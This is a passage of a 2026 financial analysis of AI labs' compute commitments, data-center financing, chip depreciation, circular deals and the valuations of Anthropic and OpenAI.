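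With flat revenue, Anthropic would lose money but could probably survive for several years. Its costs, excluding compute and the donation charge, ran at about $22 billion a year in the third quarter. If those costs held steady and Anthropic signed no new contracts, its shortfall would reach about $200 billion by the end of 2030. It had about $131 billion on hand before its share sale, and Dina reports that the November listing raised more than $100 billion, which presumably includes a $26 billion private placement. Together, these funds would just cover the shortfall.

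If price cuts halved Anthropic's revenue, the same money would run out around mid-2029. This danger is more realistic than four years of flat sales, because a lab that stopped buying compute while its rivals kept growing would probably lose customers.

OpenAI has less room for error. With 20% annual growth, its revenue would fall $256–512 billion short of its planned compute bill over four years, before salaries and other costs. Even if revenue doubled every year, it would reach about $72 billion in 2027, well below the company's $105 billion forecast. In that case, OpenAI would have to cut its planned compute spending long before 2030, and whether it could depends on how much compute it has already contracted to buy.

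### Ways out of a bad bet

A lab that has bought too little compute can cut training and move the capacity to paying customers. Anthropic had plenty to move, since most of its compute goes to research, but it still rented expensive capacity in the third quarter. This suggests that it valued its research compute at more than the rental price.

Cutting training helps a lab much less when it has bought too much compute. The lab still has to pay for the capacity and doesn't have enough customers to fill it, so it saves money only on compute it hasn't yet committed to buying.

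A lab that buys too much compute can also rent out the excess. In the spring of 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Compute was scarce, and Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% during the year. Renting works well when only that lab's models are unpopular, but badly when demand for AI is weak everywhere, because other labs will have spare capacity too.

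Finding new tenants to replace a failed lab may become harder as the labs grow. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which left many other possible tenants. Epoch AI calculated that if their share started at 20% and their compute grew by a third more each year than the world's, they would use about 80% within five years. Few other companies would then be large enough to take over a failed lab's contracts.

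Suppliers might agree to lower or later payments, because a bankrupt lab could pay them even less. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic, which gives them another reason to help it. But they compete with it too, and Anthropic warns investors that the three companies could put their own need for compute first. A developer that relied on a 20-year contract to borrow money for a power plant would be less able to accept such terms.

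Finally, a lab can raise money. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Dina reported in December, Anthropic could raise $70 billion by selling new shares equal to 5% of the company. But disappointing revenue would lower the share price just when Anthropic needed the money. OpenAI is already finding it harder to raise money. It has given investors more time to join a $20 billion round, which, if filled, would cover about six months of the cash it expects to burn in 2027. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

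## How the data centers are financed and how long the chips last

OpenAI, which has no credit rating, and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies that can borrow far more cheaply. But those companies now spend so much on data centers that some have run out of spare cash. The cloud companies increasingly rely on lenders, who need the chips to keep earning money long enough to repay the debt.

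### Spending and forecasts

In October 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total could reach $740 billion, 80% more than the roughly $410 billion the four spent in 2025. In May, Epoch AI had described growth of about 70% a year as relatively steady.

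If the four companies' capital spending grew another 70% in 2027, it would reach about $1.26 trillion. Goldman Sachs forecasts that spending on AI infrastructure as a whole will reach $1.3 trillion that year. Epoch AI says rapid growth is not guaranteed to continue after 2026, because capital spending already takes up most of these companies' operating profits.

Earlier forecasts were mostly too low. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates for the next five years. BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* (2026) gives a forecast from February, and Morales's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) gives one from July.

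| Made | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Bain: $500 billion a year by 2030 | Four companies plan up to $740 billion in 2026 |
| December 2025 | Industry estimates: over $5 trillion in five years | Goldman expects $5.9 trillion from six companies in 2026–2030 |
| February 2026 | $660–690 billion in 2026 for five companies | Up to $740 billion for four of them |
| July 2026 | $745 billion in 2026 | Up to $740 billion |

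Even the February forecast was at least 7% too low if the companies spend what they plan, although it included one more company. The July forecast looks about right, but half the year had passed by then.

Contracts for later years have grown faster still. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, and some of its leases run for 30 years.

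That count includes some spending unrelated to data centers, such as Amazon's payments for content. But it leaves out existing debt and leases already in force, as Zhao notes, and its figures for Microsoft date from June.

### Cash, bonds and separate companies

Until recently, the big technology companies paid for data centers mainly with cash from their other businesses. Spending on construction has now pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before theirs, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028, partly because suppliers will finance equipment and customers will pay in advance.

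The largest data center builders, which analysts call hyperscalers, finance part of their spending with bonds. They issued more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would cover about a third of the $863 billion a year that Goldman expects six hyperscalers to spend on AI computing in 2026 and 2027.

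In an arrangement the BIS describes, a hyperscaler can also leave the borrowing to a new company set up to own a single data center. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake in the company and signs a long lease, and the company borrows against the rent. Much of the money comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying bonds on a public market.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a data center costs $10 billion. Investors put $2 billion into the new company, including $400 million from the hyperscaler, and lenders provide the other $8 billion. The hyperscaler agrees to pay $1.2 billion a year in rent for 15 years. It has spent $400 million instead of $10 billion, and most of the debt belongs to another company, but it owes $18 billion in rent. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler's obligation closely resembles debt.

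The Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Most of this money will pay for buildings, power and chips that the companies expect to use, so the figure is not a forecast of losses.

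### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which agrees to buy the supplier's products. For example, Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which buys from Amazon.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of gross profit. But the $10 billion is its own money coming back, so it has $4 billion less cash than before and owns shares in the lab.

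If other investors would have given the lab the same $10 billion, the lab would have bought the same chips. The deal then only shifts risk to the chipmaker, which holds shares that those investors would otherwise have held.

If nobody else would have invested, the chipmaker created the sale with its own money. If the lab finds plenty of customers and the shares become worth $15 billion, the chipmaker still gains $11 billion. If it doesn't, and the shares are worth only $1 billion, the chipmaker loses $3 billion on a deal it had reported as profitable. Other companies may also have seen the $10 billion of sales and built more factories and data centers to meet demand that didn't exist.

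Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money, and its customers have paid for nearly all of its compute so far. OpenAI depends more on investors, some of whom are also its suppliers. It expects to burn nearly as much cash in 2026 as it planned to spend on compute.

The International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 circular transactions made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The companies have to repay the debt but not the equity, so at least $1.1 trillion (the commitments minus the equity), plus interest, must eventually come from customers or new investors.

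### What the financial authorities fear

Jason Wu of the IMF warned that circular deals could cause a "triple whammy" (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). If a large lab got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue from it, their shares in it would lose value, and the debt behind the deals would become riskier. An investor who owned a supplier's shares and had also lent to the lab's data center would see both investments lose value together, even if they had seemed independent.

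The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress was becoming more likely to spread. But it found that recent market swings had only limited effects on other markets and that Britain's financial system had held up well.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has become more worried during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom*, by BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate but noted that share prices had run far ahead of debt markets. By June, the BIS's annual report was warning that disappointing returns could bring a "protracted investment bust" (Fortune, 2026).

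These institutions' warnings are more useful as evidence of how losses would spread than as forecasts. None of them predicts when a crash might happen, and none is especially well placed to know how fast AI revenue will grow.

### The yearly charge for chips

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which is called depreciation, instead of subtracting the whole price from that year's profit. The number of years it assumes can greatly change its reported profit, but doesn't change how much cash it has spent.

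| Annual charge | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| **One purchase of $100 billion** | | |
| Years 1–3 | $33.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Years 4–6 | none | $16.7 billion |
| **$100 billion of chips every year** | | |
| Year 3 | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Year 6 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| **Purchases that grow 70% a year and have now reached $100 billion** | $64 billion | $39 billion |

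For a single purchase, assuming the chips last six years instead of three raises annual profit by $16.7 billion at first and lowers it by the same amount in later years. If spending is the same each year, the difference in annual profit disappears by the sixth year. If spending grows quickly, each year's new chips keep profits higher, and the increase shrinks only when growth slows.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the hyperscalers are doing this. In November 2025 he wrote on X that Nvidia's products have a cycle of two to three years, but that the companies had extended the assumed lives of their equipment. He estimated that this would understate depreciation by $176 billion over 2026–2028, or about $59 billion a year. In the table, a single purchase of roughly $350 billion of chips would produce the same annual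 difference. The companies have increased their spending sharply since then, so his method would now give a higher figure.

The companies reply that the chips do last that long, as Amazon has told its investors. Nvidia argues that its older chips still earn rental income, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA’s Older GPUs Still Earn Rent*. Nvidia releases a new chip every year or two, but this doesn't make the old ones useless.

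For 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was advancing so quickly. Burry's accusation seems too strong if he means that the companies are hiding something, since they publish these assumptions. But his doubts about the assumptions are reasonable.

### Why a working chip can still lose money

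Nvidia's evidence shows that old chips are worth running, which is a fairly easy standard to meet. A company will keep running a chip it owns as long as the rental income covers power and upkeep, but the chip has to earn much more to repay its purchase price.

Suppose a chip and its share of the data center cost $40,000, and the chip earns $15,000 in its first year after power and upkeep. If those earnings fall by 10% a year, the chip would earn about $70,000 over six years. If they fall by 40% a year, it would earn less than $36,000 over six years and never recover its cost. With the faster decline, the chip would still earn more than $1,000 in its sixth year, so its owner would have no reason to turn it off. It would earn over 80% of its six-year total in the first three years, so spreading its cost evenly over six years would make the early profits look too high.

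To settle the argument, we would need to track the rental price of a single chip model from release to retirement. In early 2026 the evidence favored the companies, because hourly rental prices for AI chips were rising. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Older chips whose rental prices also rose became more valuable as they aged, whereas depreciation schedules assume that chips lose value. But prices rose during a shortage that may be ending.

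### Falling rents in November 2026

By November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* had reported a sudden oversupply of Nvidia servers. Cailian Press's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) summarizes the report and adds price data from other sources. The B200 and B300 are Nvidia chips from Blackwell, a recent generation.

| What customers rent | Change in price | Source |
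|---|---|---|
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on contracts of several years | Down 30–40% in a few weeks | The Information |
| B200 and B300 chips for three to five years | 20% below October's average | Eugene Cheah, head of the company Featherless AI |
| Small groups of Blackwell chips from SpaceX | From about $15 an hour to $10–12 | The research firm SemiAnalysis |
| B200 chips by the hour | Down 8.8% from November 8 to 24 | The rental platform Ornn |
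| Large groups of chips for training, from SpaceX | Still rising | Elon Musk |

Prices appear to have fallen more for long contracts than for hourly rentals. If the figures are comparable, customers expect rents to keep falling, because someone signing for three years cares about the average price over that period. Burry said that if the report was right, the decline had just begun.

Part of the oversupply may be temporary. One cause was a new US export control order that left more chips than expected in the American market, which isn't evidence that customers want less AI. The other causes, higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers, reduced AI companies' demand for chips.

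Some AI developers also seem to have rented more computing capacity than they need. On December 3, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had seen startups quietly trying to rent out their excess capacity. One of these startups earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, according to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), so not all of them are failing. The market is small so far, and the evidence comes from unnamed brokers.

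A few weeks of falling rents on the newest chips can't show whether six years is the right useful life for older ones. But customers will pay less for an old chip once a better one gets cheaper, so rents for older chips will probably fall too. If new multi-year contracts stay 30–40% cheaper, owners will need much longer than they expected to recover the cost of many chips bought at 2026 prices.

Lower rents would help a lab that still needs capacity. Anthropic, for example, paid a high price for short-notice compute in the third quarter and might pay much less in 2027. But a lab that has already signed contracts at fixed prices would still owe those prices, and a rival that waited to sign could then serve customers more cheaply.

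### Who loses if a lab can't pay

If Anthropic failed, its shareholders would lose money first, and some of them are also its suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and expect it to pay them at least $276 billion for computing, so all three would lose both an investment and a customer.

If a lab stopped paying a cloud company $40 billion a year, the cloud company would still have the chips and could rent them to others. If it rented out all of the capacity at a 35% discount, it would lose $14 billion a year in revenue. If it could rent out only half at that discount, it would lose $27 billion. Amazon or Google could survive either loss, but it would be large enough to matter to their shareholders.

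Whether the lenders lose money depends mostly on who signed the lease. If a hyperscaler is the tenant of the $10 billion data center with $8 billion of debt, and the lab was only its customer, the hyperscaler still has to pay the rent and the lenders are probably safe. If the lab rented the building directly, the owners have to find another tenant. With rents down 35%, the data center might be worth only $6.5 billion. The investors would lose their whole $2 billion and the lenders would lose $1.5 billion, or 19% of what they lent.

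Smaller cloud companies fall between these two cases. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has bonds due in 2031 that recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). At that price they yield around 18%, so investors see a substantial risk that CoreWeave won't repay in full. If it lost a large customer, its lenders would have much less protection than Amazon's.

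Insurers and other institutions put money into the private credit funds, and banks provide credit lines to the companies that own the data centers. Some banks are already trying to pass the risk on. Faisal cites reports that Citi and JPMorgan have been marketing portfolios of AI-related loans. Nvidia, which sold the chips, has also promised to support some companies in its supply chain, so it could bear part of the loss. The many guarantees and resales make it hard to predict who would end up paying, which is what the Bank of England means by "opaque".

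### Power, chips and money

In early 2026, chips and compute were scarce. By November, some servers had no buyers while companies waited for data centers to house them, so buildings and power now look like a tighter limit than chips. The export order makes this harder to judge because it increased the supply of chips at the same time. Musk's report that large training clusters are still getting more expensive also suggests that suitable sites with enough power are scarce, rather than individual chips.

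A shortage of sites slows spending but doesn't necessarily hurt companies that already have capacity, because it keeps up the rents they charge. A shortage of money is more dangerous. Epoch AI calculated that once the top labs are using most of the world's AI compute, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if total capital spending more than doubled annually. Spending could grow that fast from about $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

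Higher interest rates would barely slow the strongest companies. One extra percentage point on $305 billion of bonds adds about $3 billion a year in interest, compared with $740 billion of capital spending. But a company that has to pay 18% owes $1.8 billion a year in interest on every $10 billion it borrows, and few data centers could earn that much while rents are falling. Lenders are therefore likely to stop weaker cloud companies and developers from building long before they stop Amazon or Google. Some private credit funds have already become more selective about data center deals.

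## What the valuations assume

Lenders are becoming more selective, but Anthropic has raised more than $100 billion from shareholders. Shareholders who bought at late-2026 prices need Anthropic to grow several times larger, whereas a lender only needs the borrower to survive and repay. Shareholders in OpenAI need even faster growth.

### A year of rising prices

Your AI Reference (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation in December 2025 and OpenAI's in March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion. The February figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the May figure from Anthropic (2026). Tully reported what investors expected in October, and Parekh reported the range that Anthropic set on November 10. OpenAI's figures since September come from The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) and Dina, which both relay *Financial Times* reports based on unnamed sources.

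| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $183 billion | – |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | – |
| March | – | $852 billion |
| May 28 | $965 billion | – |
| September | – | at least $1.4 trillion (sought) |
| October | $1.8–2.0 trillion (expected) | – |
| Early November | $1.26–1.4 trillion (price range) | $1.25 trillion (sought) |
| November 18 | $1.5 trillion (share sale) | – |
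| Early December | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion (still sought) |

Anthropic's valuation was about 20 times its run rate at the end of 2025, 21 times in May and 19 times at the share sale. Higher sales therefore account for nearly all of the increase in its valuation.

The November sale fell short of hopes in October, but Anthropic's price of $83 a share was above its own range of $70–78. The company also offered 980 million shares instead of 825 million, and its banks then used their option to buy another 147 million. Investors paid $93.5 billion in total, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders.

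### Why one share price gave two valuations

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at that price, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. The lower figure was below the previous day's $1.5 trillion, even though the share price had risen 17%. The valuations differ because the two reports counted different shares. The table uses Bot Mutiny's share counts from the filing, adjusted for the larger sale.

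| What the count includes | Shares | Value at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that exist | 13.4 billion | $1.30 trillion |
| Those plus the options and share awards listed in the filing | 16.2 billion | $1.58 trillion |
| The count implied by $1.5 trillion at $83 a share | 18 billion | $1.75 trillion |

The shares that Anthropic sold privately to suppliers may explain about 0.3 billion of the last step, but the source of the rest is unclear. A buyer should generally prefer a broad count, because staff who receive shares later will own part of the same profits. But a broad count slightly overstates the company's value, since staff must pay to exercise their options.

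If the *Financial Times* used the broad share count for its December valuation of $1.4 trillion, the shares had fallen to about $78, below the sale price.

### Working backwards from $1.4 trillion

Implied growth can be calculated in four steps:

1. Choose a return. An investor who wants 12% a year for five years needs Anthropic to be worth 1.4 × 1.12⁵, or about $2.5 trillion, in late 2031.
2. Choose a multiple. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, Anthropic must earn about $99 billion a year.
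3. Choose a margin. If it keeps 25% of its revenue as profit after tax, it needs revenue of about $395 billion.
4. Compare that with today. It is 4.9 times October's $81 billion run rate, which means growth of 37% a year.

The answer changes considerably with the assumptions. The table also allows for dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares, so that each existing share represents a smaller part of the company.

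| Profit margin | Price as a multiple of profit | New shares issued each year | Revenue needed in 2031 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | **25** | **none** | **$395 billion** | **37%** |
| 15% | 25 | none | $658 billion | 52% |
| 35% | 25 | none | $282 billion | 28% |
| 25% | 20 | none | $493 billion | 44% |
| 25% | 35 | none | $282 billion | 28% |
| 25% | 25 | 3% | $458 billion | 41% |
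| 15% | 20 | 3% | $953 billion | 64% |

Facebook's revenue grew 38% a year from 2014 to 2021, but from a much smaller base. For Anthropic, growth of 37% a year would be a severe slowdown. If its revenue only doubled each year, it would pass $395 billion in early 2029. The margin is the less certain assumption, because Anthropic about breaks even now and can reach a 25% margin only if its research spending grows more slowly than its sales.

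Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) calculated that the May valuation of $965 billion required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40–50%. It estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% and warned that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by at least 70%. The 85% margin from the prospectus is far above that threshold, if the two figures count the same costs. That may be why similar revenue can now support a much higher price.

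Aswath Damodaran, a valuation expert at New York University, put Anthropic's fair value at $1.48 trillion in October. He assumed that revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036, with an operating margin of a little over 27%, according to a report on the Chinese financial site JRJ. Revenue would have to grow about 29% a year for ten years. His worst case was $200 billion of revenue and his best was $1.5 trillion. In his own post, *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Damodaran doubts that anyone has tested whether customers will keep paying for Claude in a recession.

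The October price of $2 trillion was harder to justify. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* estimated a buyer's returns over ten years if revenue grew at Alphabet's best ten-year pace after 2027. If revenue in the coming year were $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2–4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. If it were $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4–13.9% a year. At a price of $1.4 trillion, the annual return would be almost four percentage points higher in either case. The low case looks pessimistic now, since Anthropic's sales were already running at $81 billion a year in October.

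The research firm New Constructs said that Anthropic would need twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation, and that it might be worth only $144 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*).

Many investors apply a multiple from similar companies instead of forecasting profits. In August, Euronext carried a report that investors were comparing Anthropic with SpaceX and Cloudflare, which traded at 41.6 times their expected 2026 revenue. Anthropic should book about $53 billion in 2026 if sales hold at October's pace, so the same multiple would value it at $2.2 trillion, close to the valuation people expected in October. If investors are too optimistic about SpaceX, this method will make them too optimistic about Anthropic as well.

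The finance scholar Ludovic Phalippou distrusts all such long-range calculations. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he suggests that the difference between a $1 trillion valuation and a $1.5 trillion one probably depends on whether the analyst assumes perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. That exaggerates the effect of this one input, but he is right that the result depends more on the inputs than on the mathematics.

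### The same calculation for OpenAI

At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would have to be worth $2.2 trillion after five years. With the same multiple and margin, it would need about $353 billion of revenue, which means growing 48% a year from its $50 billion run rate.

It also needs more outside money than Anthropic. Its July forecast implies that it will burn about $233 billion from 2027 to 2030. If it raised all of that by selling shares at today's price, it would have 19% more shares, and the required growth would rise to 53% a year. Borrowing part of the money, or selling shares at a higher price later, would reduce the dilution.

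This price would look cheap if OpenAI's own forecast proved correct. Revenue of $105 billion in 2027 implies a run rate of around $190 billion by that December, and growth of 17% a year would then be enough to reach $353 billion. Investors evidently don't fully believe the forecast.

OpenAI is valued at 25 times its reported revenue run rate, compared with 17 times for Anthropic. But if OpenAI counted cloud sales as Anthropic does, its run rate would rise to about $70 billion and its multiple would fall to 18. The two companies therefore have similar valuations on similar sales, even though OpenAI loses far more money. One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times*, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another," presumably meaning that OpenAI is worth much less.

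### A fair price when most outcomes are poor

Buyers may expect a disappointing result, with growth below 37%, and still pay $1.4 trillion for a small chance of an enormous one. The probabilities and values below are invented.

| Outcome after five years | Chance | Anthropic's value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals take most of its business | 40% | $0.2 trillion | $0.08 trillion |
| It survives but grows slowly | 35% | $1 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
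| It becomes one of the largest technology companies | 20% | $4 trillion | $0.80 trillion |
| Its AI does a large share of the world's work | 5% | $25 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| **Average** | | | **$2.48 trillion** |

The average is just enough for a 12% yearly return, so $1.4 trillion is a fair price. But buyers have a 75% chance of losing money, and half of the average comes from an outcome with a 5% chance. At the multiple and margin used above, that outcome would require $4 trillion in annual revenue.

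If the chance of the largest outcome were 2% instead of 5%, with the three points added to the worst outcome, the fair price would be about $985 billion. If it were 10%, with the extra five points taken from the worst outcome, the fair price would be $2.1 trillion. Nobody can estimate this chance well enough to tell 2% from 10%, so reasonable people reading the same accounts can disagree about Anthropic's value by a factor of two.

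### Duties, slowdowns and shares that might not pay

These calculations assume that Anthropic tries to make as much money as it can. But as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also explains that a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so public shareholders can't force the company to put profit first.

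They may not lose much. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow its AI development unless the rest of the industry does too.

Governments could impose such a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, points out that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren has warned Amodei about the risks the share sale could pose to the financial system. If a slowdown delayed Anthropic's growth by two years, a buyer who wanted a 12% annual return should pay about 20% less for the shares. But training limits on every lab would also cut research costs and let labs sell each model for longer. So a slowdown might raise profits for a few years but make the $25 trillion outcome less likely.

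That outcome is also the one where shareholders can be least sure of being paid. A government might heavily tax or take over a company that did much of the world's work, and if people lost control of the AI, shares might be worthless. If shareholders received only half the value in the largest outcome, the fair price in the example would drop from $1.4 trillion to about $1.05 trillion.

Money might also matter less to people who were already much richer, but someone who expects to lose a job to AI could reasonably pay extra for a share that pays off if that happens.

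### Buyers and doubters in November

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong on November 19, when they opened at $111.50 even as US indexes fell to seven-month lows. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic had reserved up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. Google, Nvidia and five other business partners bought another $26 billion of shares at the IPO price, Oreskovic reported. Their purchases are weaker evidence of a fair price than other investors' purchases, because the partners also profit from what Anthropic buys.

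Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, called Anthropic's opening valuation "too rich for our tastes" and cited doubts about the size of the market and the company's protection from rivals. The investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying in the IPO or soon after it, because newly listed shares are often cheaper later. That advice would apply to almost any popular share sale. Both men spoke to *Newsweek* (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

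Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, but by early November OpenAI had secured about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that no wealthy clients were interested, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list its shares at a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

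Anthropic's price also reflects a fairly small group of buyers. The public sale included about 8% of its shares. If most other holders can't or won't sell yet, the most optimistic buyers can set the price for the whole company.

### What prices reveal about expected AI progress

If investors were confident that AI would soon do most work and that Anthropic would be one of its main suppliers, they would pay far more than $1.4 trillion. If they require a 12% annual return, that price implies at most a 10% chance that Anthropic will be worth $25 trillion in five years, even if it is worthless in every other case.

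Investors may still put the chance of such AI above 10%. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. An investor who put it at 50% could still think $1.4 trillion was fair if they believed Anthropic's shareholders would have at most a one-in-five chance of owning something worth $25 trillion once such AI arrived. Google might win instead, competition might pass the benefit to customers, or governments might take the profits.

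Comparing several companies' share prices can help distinguish between some of these explanations. If a new model raises Anthropic's share price and lowers Alphabet's, investors probably expect customers to switch. If it raises the share prices of all the labs and their suppliers, investors may have become more optimistic about AI as a whole.

Interest rates avoid the problem of picking winners. In an argument first published in 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish reasoned that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. With less saving, borrowers have to offer more. A simple version of the relationship is:

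real interest rate ≈ impatience + (growth × how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer) + yearly risk of extinction

If impatience is 1% and the multiplier on growth is 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, while growth of 10% gives 11% if investors are certain of it. US government bonds paid about 5% in October, or perhaps 2–3% after inflation, so bond investors as a group don't seem to expect explosive growth soon.

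Rates are less useful for detecting a small chance of very fast growth. In the same example, a one-in-ten chance of 30% growth, with 2% growth otherwise, raises the real rate only to about 5.3%, because extra money is worth least if everyone is rich. Rates have been rising, but there are other possible reasons, including heavy borrowing to build data centers. Fear of losing a job to AI could also push rates down by making people save more.

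Chow and colleagues' argument also relies on investors who foresee the change having enough money to move the bond market. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet on higher rates, but may have to wait years for others to agree and can lose a lot of money in the meantime. Betting on extinction is even less attractive, because the investor has to collect and spend the winnings before it happens.
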